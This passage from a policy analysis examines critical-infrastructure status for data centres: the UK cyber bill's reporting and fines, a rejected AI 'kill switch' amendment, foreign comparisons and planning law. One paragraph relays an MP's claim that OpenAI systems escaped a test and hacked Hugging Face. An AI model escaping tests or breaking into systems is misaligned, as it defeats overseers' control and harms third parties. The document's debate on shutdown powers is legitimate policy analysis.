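The opposite argument is that governments ordinarily have little power over data centres, and critical-infrastructure laws give them more. British regulators have had no minimum standards to enforce, so they have had little reason to learn who runs data centres or what goes wrong inside them. Australia's Act, by contrast, sets up a register of critical assets, which helps the government find out where data centres are.

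Natalie Black of Ofcom told MPs that supervising data centres under the British Bill meant "quite a substantial increase in responsibilities", and that the regulator was using the time before the law took effect to get to know the industry, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witnesses*. Operators would report incidents to both Ofcom and the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours and give a full account within 72. These would include intrusions that had not yet done any damage, the minister told the Lords. Regulators could recover all their costs from the companies they oversee. Another minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Commons committee that the rules on critical suppliers would partly cover sites below the size threshold that essential services depend on, as Parallel Parliament records.

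The Bill would also create national security directions, which are binding orders from a minister to a company. The minister told the Lords that the government currently has no emergency power within the regulations, even if the intelligence agencies learn of an incident that threatens the country. The minister called the directions "essential last-resort levers" and gave the example of requiring an organisation to remove an intruder from its network.

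These powers are all meant to keep networks secure, and they would give the government very little information about what the chips compute. A developer could train a dangerous model exactly as planned, with excellent security, and have no incident to report. Some MPs seem to have noticed this gap, and one amendment before the Commons in June would have sent technical information about incidents involving machine learning to the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, within 72 hours. Even that amendment would not have covered a training run in which nothing went wrong. A policy label on its own provides none of these powers, so the lever argument depends on statutes.

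The campaign group ControlAI, which wants binding rules on the most powerful AI, and the Labour and Co-operative MP Alex Sobel made the most determined attempt to use this machinery for AI safety. They proposed the last-resort power as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with support from eleven MPs from several parties. Sobel told the Commons that the government can regulate data centres if they are in Britain. On 2 June 2026, he said that data centres were now part of critical national infrastructure, yet the state could not "pull the plug" on one during an AI-driven cyber attack (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). He expected this to surprise most of the public. He also wanted the power to apply if someone used British data centres to develop superintelligent AI, meaning systems beyond human ability and possibly beyond human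 control.

In Sobel's argument, a data centre is both an asset to protect and a possible source of danger. Writing in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he said the kill switch was meant to protect critical national infrastructure from autonomous AI, and pointed to the OpenAI systems that escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, focused more on sovereignty, saying in a post quoted in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* that Britain was not truly sovereign on AI if it could not stop such threats on its own soil.

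The Bill was also a practical choice because it was already going through Parliament, defined a data centre, and gave ministers a power to make regulations, to which the amendment attached the shutdown power. Another attraction, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, was that the clause might have put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. In September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones took up the idea in the Lords. He called it a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could compromise critical national infrastructure, according to Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026). Members of the US Congress from both parties have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act (Fortune, 2026).

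The lever argument would be much weaker if Ofcom supervised data centres for some years and learned nothing useful about the AI work inside them. It would also be weaker if governments could get the same control without critical status, and there is already some evidence that they can. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export-control law to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic then withdrew them from the market altogether, according to Startup Coalition's *Trump’s Anthropic Kill Switch is the AI Wake Up Call Britain Needs*. The order went to the developer and worked overnight, without anyone having to decide whether a data centre was critical.

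### Whether a national switch would work

The British government rejected the last-resort power in September 2026, for reasons that had little to do with critical infrastructure. It argued that blocking dangerous models inside Britain would achieve little if the same systems were still available or under development elsewhere, according to the BBC's account, as relayed by Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that the Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". The headline of TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) makes the same point more bluntly, about systems built in the United States.

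Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for warnings about superintelligence, said he understood the British parliament's decision to reject an AI off switch, according to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026). He thinks one country cannot run an effective switch without the cooperation of AI providers and the rest of the infrastructure. The head of Civo, a British cloud company, told Kelly that a switch solves only half the problem as long as foreign providers have their own. Civo would gain if British customers left those providers, but the American order in June supports the point.

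The objection is right about models that are already in use. If an AI system running in Virginia attacks a British hospital, closing a data centre in Slough will not help. The objection is weaker against Sobel's two cases, an attack launched from machines in Britain and dangerous training on British soil. Smith (2026) observes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that Britain has no developer of leading general-purpose models, so the second case is rare for now. The fact that some systems can only be shut down abroad is also no reason for Britain to lack the power to shut down those at home. Barnett agrees that restraint has to be global, but a state that cannot check and stop training within its own borders has nothing to offer in a negotiation with its rivals.

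The objection about foreign models is weakest in the United States because, according to Barnett, most AI chips are in American data centres. But critical status also gives the government the fewest powers over operators there, because the sector system is mostly voluntary. Britain is close to having a binding statute but hosts little of the training that people fear.

The government could also reach foreign developers through their British customers. In October, Smith writes, it proposed a clause that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. If an energy company or data centre in Britain relied on a model, the model's developer could come within the Bill as a critical supplier. Smith opposes this and warns of the harm friction can do, citing research from the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in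 the UK compared with the US.

Other critics think shutdown powers are themselves dangerous. A mistaken order could stop payments or hospital systems, an intruder might trigger the switch, and a government could use it for leverage, as many in Britain felt the Americans had done in June. According to The European's *Britain must shape AI future*, Liz Kendall, as a minister, called proposals to pause AI a "double betrayal", though she was objecting to the economic message. The AI entrepreneur Nik Kairinos, quoted by TechRound, accepts the need for a switch but only as a last resort, because people will have missed earlier warnings by the time anyone uses it.

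A single emergency could disprove the claim that national powers are useless, if the danger came from machines in Britain and the operator would not or could not stop them. The claim that these powers are dangerous is easier to test in advance. The amendment would have made operators rehearse a shutdown regularly. If rehearsals showed that staff could cut off one AI system without bringing down neighbouring ones, and that hired hackers could not trigger the shutdown, there would be much less reason to worry about accidents and intruders. Rehearsals cannot settle the worry that governments would misuse the power.

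## What protection the status adds and what duties come with it

Critical status could make a data centre safer in two ways. The government can help the operator with advice, warnings and a quicker emergency response, or it can compel the operator to take precautions that it would otherwise skip. British operators have had some of this help since September 2024, but Parliament has not finished passing the law that would compel them to take precautions.

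### What operators receive

Advice is the easiest benefit to deliver and depends least on the status. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and NPSA's predecessor published joint guidance on data-centre security in 2022, two years before the designation. Any British organisation can also sign up for the NCSC's free Early Warning service, which alerts it to signs of an attack on its network. The designation added officials who follow the industry and gave operators higher priority when they need help from the security agencies.

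Critical status does not guarantee that operators receive good intelligence about particular threats, which is more useful than general guidance. Energy and communications have had the status for far longer than data centres, yet a House of Lords committee called in November 2026 for the government and critical-infrastructure operators to share threat intelligence more effectively, according to DIGIT's *Are We Unprepared For Major Cyber Disruption?* (2026). Banks have partly solved the problem by running two voluntary bodies that pool information about attacks. The Conservative MP Ben Spencer cited these bodies as a model in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting)* and wanted ministers to review whether other industries need similar ones. Data-centre companies could set up such a body without any designation.

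In an emergency, officials are supposed to coordinate the operator's access to the police and fire services and help with recovery. This would probably matter most if several sites failed at once and competed for the same engineers, diesel and spare parts. But the operator has no right to any of this help. The Court of Appeal held in 1997 that a fire brigade has no common-law duty to answer a call for help, so a company whose building burned down could not sue the brigade for sending its engines elsewhere. Courts do sometimes hold public bodies to their promises, but only if the promise was "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", as a leading tax case put it. An announcement that a team of officials will coordinate support falls well short of that test. Operators are relying instead on the government's own reasons to help when a site full of NHS records fails.

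The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make one of these promises firmer. The Bill amends the NIS Regulations, which require GCHQ (the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC) to issue early warnings and respond to incidents that regulated companies report. Once data centres come under the regulations, an operator could argue that a refusal to respond was unlawful. It would find it much harder to challenge a slow or minimal response, because the regulations set no standard for responses.

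Operators can also receive benefits that are separate from critical status, though people may confuse the two. Sites in AI Growth Zones get faster grid connections and lower energy bills. Under a voluntary Data Centre Covenant, published in October 2026, "strategic" sites that pass tests on community benefit and environmental standards get help connecting to the grid, according to Clark and colleagues. These benefits depend on a data centre's location or its developer's promises, and a site can have critical status without getting either.

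### What the British Bill would require

The government introduced the Bill on 12 November 2025, the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, and the Lords then amended it. MPs did not accept all the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter reports that the Bill returns to the Lords on 7 December. The two Houses must still agree on a final text before the Bill can receive Royal Assent. Even then, the data-centre duties will have to wait for secondary legislation and a code of practice.

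The Bill's threshold is 1 megawatt for most sites and 10 megawatts for sites that a company runs solely for its own use. Ministers will be able to adjust these thresholds as technology and the market change, according to the UK Government's factsheet on the Bill. In its April 2025 policy statement, the government estimated that the 1-megawatt threshold would bring in 182 co-location sites run by 64 operators.

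One MP objected in committee that "capacity is not the same as criticality", according to the transcript on Westminster Brief. A large data hall kept as a backup may pose less risk than a small one that many services depend on. The rules on critical suppliers could cover some small sites, but the thresholds don't exempt large backup halls. Including them costs their owners some money but doesn't harm the public, so the rule errs on the side of safety for large sites and relies on the regulator's judgement for small ones.

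According to Gowling WLG, an operator must register with Ofcom within three months of coming under the rules, supply contact details and keep them up to date. A register would give the regulator a reliable list of large data centres, which is useful because British statistics do not classify data centres as an industry. An overseas company must also comply if it provides the service in Britain.

The main duty is to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to the networks and systems that support the data-centre service. These include redundancy and recovery plans to keep the service running, as well as defences against intruders. The Bill does not set detailed standards, but a DSIT code of practice will indicate what counts as appropriate. In August 2026 the government proposed further measures for essential services, including a possible ban on buying from risky vendors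 (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*).

Gowling WLG notes that the requirements focus on the operator's own systems. For a landlord, these are the computers that control cooling, power and door locks, while the tenants look after their own servers. If an AI developer rents the hall, a thief could break into its servers over the internet and copy a model without touching any system that the landlord has a duty to protect. The Bill is therefore better suited to preventing outages than to preventing model theft, although theft is the stronger reason for treating a training site as critical.

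An operator that becomes aware of a reportable incident, such as an intruder in the cooling controls, must notify Ofcom and the NCSC within 24 hours and send them a full report within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The first notice need only identify the company, the service and the incident. The full report covers the nature of the incident and its consequences, so far as the operator knows them. Secondary legislation will define which incidents and near misses are significant enough to report, probably by scale, duration and effect. A government amendment of October 2026 also deals with incidents involving AI.

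An MP asked what would happen if a data centre had promised its customers confidentiality. The minister replied only that the first notice needs to contain little information. A contract cannot override a statutory duty, so the operator would still have to report. Operators would be sensible to rewrite their contracts before the rules start.

After the full report, the operator must work out which customers the incident has probably harmed, tell them what happened and keep them informed. This duty covers only the operator's own customers. If a hospital buys software from a company that rents space in the data centre, the operator must warn the software company, and the hospital depends on that company to pass the warning on. Software companies that count as managed service providers or digital service providers would have their own notification duties, which would help some of these indirect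 customers.

The Bill also raises the maximum fines and ties them to turnover, as Pinsent Masons' *New cyber obligations for tech suppliers and data centres* reports. The 2018 regulations cap fines at £17 million. Under the Bill as introduced, the limit for serious breaches is £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and for lesser ones £10 million or 2 per cent. A company with a turnover of £1 billion could therefore be fined £40 million for a serious breach. The fines address DSIT's complaint that operators ignore losses that fall on other people, because they make operators bear some of those losses. The Bill sets separate penalties for breaching its national security directions.

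### Whether anyone will enforce it

The original Bill gave data centres two regulators, Ofcom and the Technology Secretary. Companies complained that this would be complicated and make accountability unclear, and in February 2026 the government moved amendments to make Ofcom the sole regulator. Ofcom now has to find the staff, and regulators had told MPs that week that people with cyber-security skills were hard to recruit. The minister pointed to regulators' power to recover costs from companies, but funding salaries this way does not increase the number of qualified applicants.

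Spencer said regulators had used the existing NIS rules so rarely that people had told him the rules were ineffective. He acknowledged that a low number of penalties does not prove poor compliance. Companies may have obeyed the rules, or regulators may have persuaded them informally. But he was right to worry that Parliament could pass the Bill, assume it had solved the problem and leave operators working much as before.

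The House of Lords National Resilience Committee said in *Are we ready?* (2026), published on 16 November, that the government "appears complacent" and that the country was underprepared for several emergencies at once. According to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026), the Bill would provide "useful baseline requirements" but was limited in scope. Besides better intelligence-sharing, the committee wanted wider cyber regulation, regulators with enough money and staff to enforce it, and a legal duty on companies and public bodies to run regular stress tests.

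A Cabinet Office spokesperson promised to review the report carefully and said the action the committee called for was "exactly what this government is doing". The spokesperson did not address the complaint about scope. The government normally has two months to respond fully to a Lords committee, so a better answer may come in January.

For data centres, the complaint about scope is the least important of these criticisms, because the Bill already covers the large ones. It matters more for the retailers, manufacturers and public bodies that the Bill leaves out. The proposed stress tests would help data centres more than a wider scope would. An operator's recovery plan can satisfy a regulator even if the backup cooling would fail to start in a heatwave. A test would expose that fault before the cooling is needed.

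Martin reports that peers also defeated the government twice in October, voting for a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cyber security and for regular reviews of whether the legislation works. The government had planned a report every five years. MPs had already complained about that interval in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting)* (2026), because the European Union reviews its rules every three years. Under the government's plan, ministers could be applying the 2026 thresholds to data centres in 2031 before anyone has to report on whether those thresholds were right.

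### Duties in other jurisdictions

The British Bill's reporting deadlines are nearly the same as those in the EU's NIS2 directive. Australia requires companies to report the most serious incidents sooner, but the fines they face are much smaller.

| Law | First report | Later report | Maximum penalty for a company | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced | 24 hours | 72 hours | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | No |
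| EU NIS2 Directive, as adopted | 24 hours | 72 hours, then a final report within a month | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for "essential" entities | Yes, through national law |
| Australian Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | 12 hours for a significant impact, 72 hours for a lesser one | Written report if the first was oral | Under A$100,000 for failing to report | Yes |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Updates when substantial new information emerges | No set fine; subpoena, then court action | Only once a final rule takes effect |

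Unlike the British Bill, NIS2 makes a company's management approve the security measures and allows member states to hold managers liable for breaches. That should help with a problem MPs raised about British companies, that their boards often leave cyber security to the IT department. EU law also already defines a serious incident at a data centre, while British operators are still waiting for an equivalent definition. The EU definition, set out in a 2024 implementing regulation, includes cases where the service becomes completely unavailable, its availability is limited for more than an hour, or someone compromises physical access to the building.

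Australian operators of critical data sites must have a written programme for managing risks, and the board must approve an annual report on it. The programme has to cover physical attacks, natural hazards, disloyal staff and suppliers as well as hacking. This breadth suits data centres better than a network security law would, because heat caused the NHS failures and drones caused the ones in the Gulf. The minister can impose extra duties on the most important systems, such as cyber exercises and vulnerability assessments. The Act's weakness is that it normally doesn't cover a site that only trains AI models.

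Singapore's new law combines security with industrial policy. According to Lee, operators must meet rules on resilience and energy efficiency, and may face regulatory action if they fail to deliver the economic benefits they promised. Neither Britain nor Australia ties a data centre's security duties to its operator's promises of growth.

In the United States, most of what the government offers critical sectors and asks of them remains voluntary. The main cross-sector exception is the 2022 incident-reporting Act, but Congress left the details to CISA, and no company has to report under the Act until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version to May 2026. The proposal would have covered more than 300,000 organisations, including nearly every critical-sector company too big to count as a small business. Most large data-centre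 companies would be covered as part of the information technology sector.

The American Act also has gentler enforcement. If a company fails to report, CISA first asks for the information, then issues a subpoena, and can finally refer the matter to the Attorney General, who may take the company to court. The Act sets no minimum standard of security, so a data centre with terrible defences can comply as long as it reports breaches promptly.

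### The UN norm against attacking critical infrastructure

Critical status also has a minor role in international law and diplomacy. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all states to follow them. Under one norm, a state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity, contrary to its obligations under international law, that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or stops it from serving the public. A later UN group confirmed in 2021 that each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical. By designating data centres, Britain has therefore told other governments that it considers these facilities covered by the norm.

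The UN norm against cyberattacks on critical infrastructure is voluntary, and no court enforces it. Hackers still cut power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine in the same month that the General Assembly endorsed it. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The norm makes it easier for governments to condemn such attacks together, which may deter a state that cares about its reputation.

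Its wording also protects infrastructure that serves the public, so a data centre that only trains models has a weak claim to protection. A spy who copies a model does not clearly violate it, because it concerns damage and disruption.

In war, the lawfulness of attacking a site depends on how the site is used, not on its official status. The law of armed conflict allows an attack on an object that makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A cloud site that runs military software could meet that test even if hospitals also use it. The attacker would still have to take precautions and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. Iran's stated reason for choosing the Bahrain site, that it might support enemy military work, was relevant to the test, whether or not it was true. The UN norm did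 not apply to those strikes because it covers cyber operations, and Iran used drones and missiles.

### How to tell whether the status works

Nobody has published evidence that critical status has reduced incidents at British data centres. The NCSC dealt with 204 nationally significant cyber incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. The designation came at the start of the later period, but the figures cover the whole economy, so neither a rise nor a fall would show whether it had an effect.

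Recorded incidents at data centres will almost certainly rise when the reporting duties begin, because operators will have to disclose incidents they used to keep private. DSIT has admitted that its earlier data were patchy, so there is no good baseline, and the effect of the 2024 designation alone may never be measurable.

The small number of sites also makes it hard to tell whether the duties work. Suppose that one in twenty of the 182 co-location sites has a serious failure each year, or about nine sites, and that the new duties cut this to six. Chance alone would move a yearly count of nine up or down by about three, so one year of data could not show whether the duties had helped. Over five years before and five years after, the totals would be about 45 and 30. That difference would still fall slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, even though cutting failures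 by a third would be a great success.

Researchers would do better to measure things that happen more often than disasters. Ofcom could record how long each outage lasts, how many customers it affects and how quickly the site recovers. It could also have professional testers try to break into a sample of sites before the duties start and again two years later. If the testers broke into half the sites the first time and a fifth the second time, that would be good evidence of better security, even if no real attacker had tried.

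The Bill also makes it possible to compare sites with and without the duties, because they will apply to a 6-megawatt site that rents out space but not to an in-house site of the same size. If the rented sites improved faster, the duties would be the most likely reason, though the comparison would depend on in-house operators sharing their data voluntarily. All of these methods require measurements from before the rules take effect, which the government still has time to collect.

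## Whether the status takes siting decisions away from local government

Ministers in England can take the decision on a data centre away from the local council. Their powers come from planning law and do not depend on whether data centres are critical national infrastructure (CNI). In the United States, cities and counties decide most applications under powers their states give them, and federal critical-infrastructure policy does not override those powers. A council or minister may still treat the status as a sign of national need when weighing a project, as CPRE Hertfordshire fears and some operators hoped.

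### Why people confuse the status with the planning route

The Planning Act 2008 created the category of nationally significant infrastructure projects (NSIPs) in energy, transport, water, wastewater and waste, which ministers decide instead of councils. In a planning policy consultation in July 2024, about six weeks before it designated data centres as critical, the government asked whether they should be able to use this route too. In an October 2025 statement, published in Parallel Parliament's *National Infrastructure Planning* (2025), the minister traced the inclusion of data centres to that consultation. The regulations that included them took effect on 8 January 2026.

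Developers may "opt in" if the minister thinks the project is of national significance and it meets the other requirements of section 35 of the 2008 Act, according to the statement published by UK Parliament. Critical status is not one of those requirements. Lichfields, a planning consultancy, says the opt-in "is not an entitlement" and that developers must show the minister why their project is nationally significant.

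Lawyers sometimes blur the distinction between critical national infrastructure status and planning rules. Travers Smith's *Planning Data Centres in the UK* says that by opening the NSIP route the government recognised data centres as critical national infrastructure "in planning terms". CMS's *Powering the Future* says the 2024 designation has significant planning implications, but accepts that it does not in itself impose any new requirements.

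The security and planning systems have very different size thresholds. The government's draft policy proposes a threshold of 100 megawatts for NSIP data centres, according to UK Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence* (2026). A 50-megawatt co-location site belongs to a sector with critical status and would have security duties under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but it would fall below that threshold, so its developer would normally apply to the council. A 300-megawatt campus for training AI models could go to ministers before it was built and before any hospital or bank relied on it.

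Older critical sectors have planning privileges, which may be why people expect data centres to gain them. Electricity and water companies can carry out some works without applying for planning permission and buy certain land compulsorily. Parliament gave them these rights in statutes on electricity, water and planning because they are utilities with duties to supply the public, and it has not given data-centre operators the same rights.

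Similar terms add to the confusion. Since 2024, energy policy has described low-carbon infrastructure as a "critical national priority", which strengthens the case for approving it. The Treasury now also proposes the label "Critical National Importance" for a few energy projects. Neither term means CNI or covers data centres.

### How a data centre gets consent in England

Most developers apply to the council first. The council publicises the application, consults bodies such as the highways authority, and decides whether the project needs an environmental impact assessment, a formal study of its likely significant effects. Planning officers then write a report and, for a large scheme, councillors usually vote. By law they must follow the local development plan unless other relevant considerations justify departing from it. Travers Smith lists the usual issues as land use, appearance, traffic,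 energy, flooding and noise.

The council has 13 weeks to decide a major application, or 16 if the project needs an environmental impact assessment. The developer can agree to more time and often does. Osborne Clarke's *Planning, AI and cyber rule changes bring new risks* (2026) cites findings by engineers at Hoare Lea that data centres took about 18 months on average to secure planning consent, and that poor community engagement had contributed to opposition in 26 applications.

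The council regulates the building and its effects on the area. Councillors can limit noise or require landscaping, but planning permission does not normally regulate what the computers do. An operator that switches a data hall from hosting patient records to training AI models would not ordinarily need to apply for permission again.

A minister can "call in" a planning application before the council issues its decision. A planning inspector then holds an inquiry and makes a recommendation, and the minister decides. Councils must notify the minister before approving certain large developments in the green belt, then wait 21 days to give the minister time to call in the application.

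If the council refuses permission or misses its deadline, the developer can appeal, normally within six months. An inspector decides most appeals, but the minister can "recover" an important one and decide it instead. Residents cannot appeal if the council approves a data centre they oppose. They can ask the minister to call in the application before the council issues its decision. Afterwards, their main option is judicial review, in which a court examines only whether the decision was lawful.

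On the NSIP route, the developer first asks for a section 35 direction, and the minister has 28 days to respond unless more information is needed. The developer then prepares the application. Osborne Clarke told clients in June 2026 to expect compulsory consultation of local people at this stage, although the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 loosens the pre-application rules. The Planning Inspectorate has 28 days to decide whether to accept the application. After a preparatory stage, inspectors have up to six months to examine it and three more to report. The minister then has three months to decide, and can extend the deadline.

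| Route | Who starts it | Who decides | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council application | Developer | Council | 13 weeks, or 16 with an environmental impact assessment |
| Call-in | Minister, before the council issues its decision | Minister, after an inspector's report | No fixed limit; the minister sets a timetable and can change it |
| Appeal | Developer, normally within six months | Inspector, or the minister in a recovered appeal | No fixed limit for the decision |
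| NSIP | Developer, if the minister agrees | Minister, after an inspector's report | 28 days to accept, six months to examine, three to report, three to decide |

The NSIP route is more predictable than the others but may not be much faster. Acceptance, examination, report and decision take about 13 months, and the preparatory stage before the examination typically adds around three. The total of about 16 months excludes work before the application, while Hoare Lea's average for data centres in general is 18 months. Travers Smith points out that one development consent order, the NSIP equivalent of planning permission, can replace several separate consents, such as those for access roads. The order can also authorise compulsory purchase.

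The council can still submit a local impact report, which the minister must take into account, and residents can register to make their case to the inspectors. But the council no longer decides the application, and national policy will carry more weight than the local plan. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026), which is open for consultation until 8 January 2027, contains a presumption that ministers will grant consent. MPs planned to question this presumption on 7 December, according to UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of the draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026). Their committee is also asking whether the draft gives the right weight to local benefits and protects the green belt.

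Ministers have already acted before the text is final. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Data Centre Campus, Longmarsh Green Energy, Norfolk* (2026) records that they published a section 35 direction on 4 December for a campus proposed by EPL Norfolk Ltd. An earlier candidate is a £2 billion data centre at Wapseys Wood in Buckinghamshire, which could run on gas. Osborne Clarke calls it the first proposed data centre to be considered as a nationally significant infrastructure project (NSIP).

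The 2025 Act also provides a power to direct individual projects out of the NSIP system. Osborne Clarke suggests this could help where a data centre shares a site with a power station and a single process could deal with both.

### How much weight the status carries

Critical status can influence an English planning decision as a "material consideration", a relevant factor that the decision-maker may take into account. Councillors, inspectors and ministers choose how much weight to give it, and a court will interfere only if their choice was irrational or they misunderstood the law. The status can support an argument that the country needs data centres, but it does little to show whether one is needed on a particular site.

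Lichfields lists the designation, national planning policy and "various appeal precedents" as signs of the government's positive attitude to data centres. A developer's barrister would use the designation in much the same way at an inquiry. But this does not show that any appeal would have been decided differently without the designation.

National planning policy gives developers a more direct argument. According to Clark and colleagues, whenever an English council draws up its local policies or rules on an application, the country's need for data centres must carry "substantial weight". Pinsent Masons adds that the August 2026 version of the policy requires land to be allocated for uses that include data centres. Cornerstone Barristers' *The revised NPPF* explains that, since 17 August 2026, local policies that are materially inconsistent with national decision-making policies get only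 "very limited weight".

The approval at Abbots Langley in Hertfordshire shows how hard it is to separate the designation's effect from other influences. Three Rivers District Council refused permission for the data centre and the developer appealed. Ministers took over ("recovered") the appeal in July 2024, before data centres had critical status, so the designation cannot explain that step. They approved the project in May 2025, when the sector had the status and a more favourable national planning policy was in force. The designation may have strengthened the argument for approval, but so did the new policy and a government elected on a promise of growth.

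Hertsmere's own councillors granted outline permission for the Potters Bar data centre. The council leader later welcomed Equinix, but that does not show why the councillors had voted for the scheme. If a planning committee approved development on farmland believing that the site itself already had critical status, opponents would have a reasonable ground for judicial review.

The dispute over a data centre at Iver in Buckinghamshire shows that national importance does not excuse a procedural mistake. After the council refused permission, ministers approved the data centre in July 2025 without requiring an environmental impact assessment. Foxglove and the climate charity Global Action Plan challenged the approval in court. In January 2026 the government conceded that the permission should be quashed, because ministers had relied on measures to limit the environmental harm without ensuring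 that the developer would have to carry them out. Osborne Clarke concludes that developers must identify such measures correctly and secure them.

Councils can face the same challenge. Business Quarter's *Data centre planning faces emissions challenge* (2026) reports that Foxglove is preparing a case against Central Bedfordshire Council, which approved a development at Houghton Regis without an environmental impact assessment. Campaigners say the council did not properly assess the development's greenhouse gas emissions. Leaving decisions with local government therefore does not guarantee that opponents will win, or even that anyone will study the effects that concern them.

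### The proposal to limit judicial review

Parliament has made it harder to bring weak legal challenges against nationally significant infrastructure projects (NSIPs). Previously, a claimant could seek permission on paper, ask again at a hearing and then try the Court of Appeal. The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 sends every claim straight to a hearing, and if the judge finds it "totally without merit", the claimant cannot appeal. New court rules also assign these cases to specialist judges and set target times. These changes apply to any data centre that gets consent as an NSIP, whether or not it is designated critical national infrastructure.

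The Treasury wants to go further. The UK Government's *Getting Britain Building*, published on 20 May 2026, proposes two optional mechanisms that both need new legislation.

The more drastic option is parliamentary authorisation. The Energy Secretary would select a project of Critical National Importance, and the House of Commons would vote to confirm the choice. Inspectors would examine the project in the normal way, and the Commons would vote again on the final decision. If MPs approved it, the consent would have a status similar to an Act of Parliament, and opponents could challenge it only on human rights grounds. This route is only for energy projects, so a data centre would not qualify, though a power station that supplied one might conceivably do so.

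The second mechanism, a "challenge window", would be available for all NSIPs and so could cover data centres. The minister would publish a draft decision, and opponents would have a fixed period to file legal challenges. The minister could then correct any mistakes before finalising the decision. Courts would have to refuse permission for a later challenge on any issue that nobody had raised during the consent process or the window.

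In the Iver case, a challenge window would have let campaigners point out that the environmental measures were not secure, and ministers could have fixed the problem without months of litigation. But if nobody had noticed until after the window closed, the courts would have had to reject the claim. If parliamentary authorisation had extended to data centres, a court probably could not have quashed the permission for that mistake at all.

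In HM Treasury's *Reeves to use Parliament to drive through power plants and infrastructure*, a spokesperson blamed judicial review for delaying "vital infrastructure" and said Parliament must "take back control". The Ministry of Justice's *Judicial Review Reforms Beyond Nationally Significant Infrastructure* (2026) gives better evidence for the complaint. Claims against nationally significant infrastructure projects took about 16 months on average to finish, although few had overturned a consent by October 2024, when Lord Banner KC reviewed them for the government. Restricting these claims would therefore mainly spare developers delay, since the courts were already rejecting most of them.

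Patrick McAlary of the Institute for Government, a think tank, accepts that there are good reasons to protect critical energy projects from delay. But in *Government should approach reducing risk of judicial review with care*, he argues that closing off legal challenges without another form of scrutiny would meet opposition, and that MPs would in effect be rubber-stamping projects. He also wants the government to explain why a reformed version of the existing procedure for infrastructure bills would not work.

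Most data centres still go through councils or appeals, where the 2025 Act's limits on legal challenges do not apply. The Ministry of Justice asked in July 2026 whether to extend them to other important planning decisions, and its consultation closed on 27 August. An extension could affect far more data centres than the parliamentary route, because it would reach cases like Iver and Houghton Regis. People with serious claims would lose little, because the strictest limit applies only to claims that a judge finds hopeless. Challengers already usually have only six weeks from the decision to go to court.

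### Why most American siting power is local

American states have general authority over land use, and most delegate much of it to cities and counties. Local zoning divides an area into districts and sets what people may build in each. If the district does not allow data centres, the developer needs a rezoning or a special permit, and local officials usually vote on the request after a public hearing. Local control varies by state, and Texas counties, for example, generally have no zoning power outside the cities.

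Congress can override these decisions through preemption, in which the law of a higher level of government displaces state or local law. It has done so for interstate gas pipelines, which a federal commission authorises. For mobile-phone masts, it left zoning with local governments but barred them from prohibiting service altogether. In both cases Congress passed a statute that dealt with siting. The presidential documents that list the critical-infrastructure sectors do not deal with siting, so a data centre in one of those sectors still needs its local permits.

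On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026), in *Data Center Opponents Won’t Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*, report that the Act sets tighter deadlines for environmental reviews and permits and gives developers more protection from legal challenges. It also reduces some state powers, including those to challenge projects over water quality and to delay certain interstate transmission lines. Experts expect it to speed up delivery of the power lines that data centres need.

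The Act does not give the federal government control over where data centres are built. Most are on private land, where developers need state and local approval. Mariel Nanasi, whose group is fighting an Oracle project in New Mexico, told Liu and colleagues that opponents still have the power to block many projects "and we intend to use it". Tony Mendoza, a Sierra Club lawyer involved in a challenge to gas plants for Meta's data centre in Louisiana, said the law would do nothing to slow local opposition there. Both campaigners have a reason to sound confident, but Justin Teresi, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, agreed that many zoning and permitting decisions remain with state and local governments.

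The Act may still weaken opponents of data centres indirectly. A town can refuse a data centre but has less influence over a transmission line that makes the site attractive. On the other hand, the Act requires large data centres to pay for infrastructure that households might otherwise fund through their bills, and promises local authorities technical help in assessing projects. If those provisions work, they will address the common objection about household bills, but residents could still object to noise, heat and water use.

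### States that override local control, and states that strengthen it

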